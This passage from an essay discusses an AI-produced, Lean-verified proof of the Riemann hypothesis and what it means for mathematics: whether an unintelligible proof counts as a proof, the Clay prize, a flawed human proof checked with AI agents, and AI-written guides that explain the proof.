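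Tao's essay explains why solving problems used to work as a stand-in for progress on the other goals of mathematics. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other researchers then learned, taught to students and wrote textbooks about. AI companies have strong financial reasons to pursue solutions, the goal that is easiest to measure, and they can now reach it without advancing the others.

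De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether such a thing should count as a proof. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it. A proof is special because people can, in principle, check it themselves instead of taking anyone's word that the theorem is true. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the code is trusting a program and the people who ran it.

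The classification of finite simple groups is a problem for this view, because nearly every mathematician who uses it trusts others that it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often have to trust one another outside their own expertise, and they could reply that some expert has understood each part. But intelligibility would then be a matter of degree, and experts may soon understand each part of the Riemann proof too. Calling that proof "incomplete", as Tao does, seems more accurate than denying that it is a proof.

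A proof that mathematicians can read may still fail, as a human proof released on the same day did. Alessandro Masullo had worked for years without AI on his 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

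The dispute also affects the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution. By 4 December, the institute had not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

A more hopeful reply to the medallists is that AI may soon explain the proofs too. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can follow, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic, but says he held his views before then. McBurnett sees the burst of AI-assisted guides to the Riemann proof as a sign this is already happening.

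Tao describes a project from before the Riemann proof, called First Proof, in which experts refereed AI answers to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. On seven of them, at least one of the four AI systems produced an answer that needed at most minor revisions. Referees can judge whether an answer is correct and clear, but their verdict doesn't show whether readers could apply its ideas to a new problem. Nobody has yet tested whether readers of the guides to the Riemann proof can do that.

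Many mathematicians can benefit without reading any of the guides. Yates points out that people had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". These results became unconditional as soon as the proof was verified, and anyone can now use them without knowing what a theta lift is. People who only need the answer have gained first, while the number theorists who want to know why the hypothesis is true are still reading. This reverses the order for cohomology, where specialists gained first and other mathematicians had to wait decades for textbooks.
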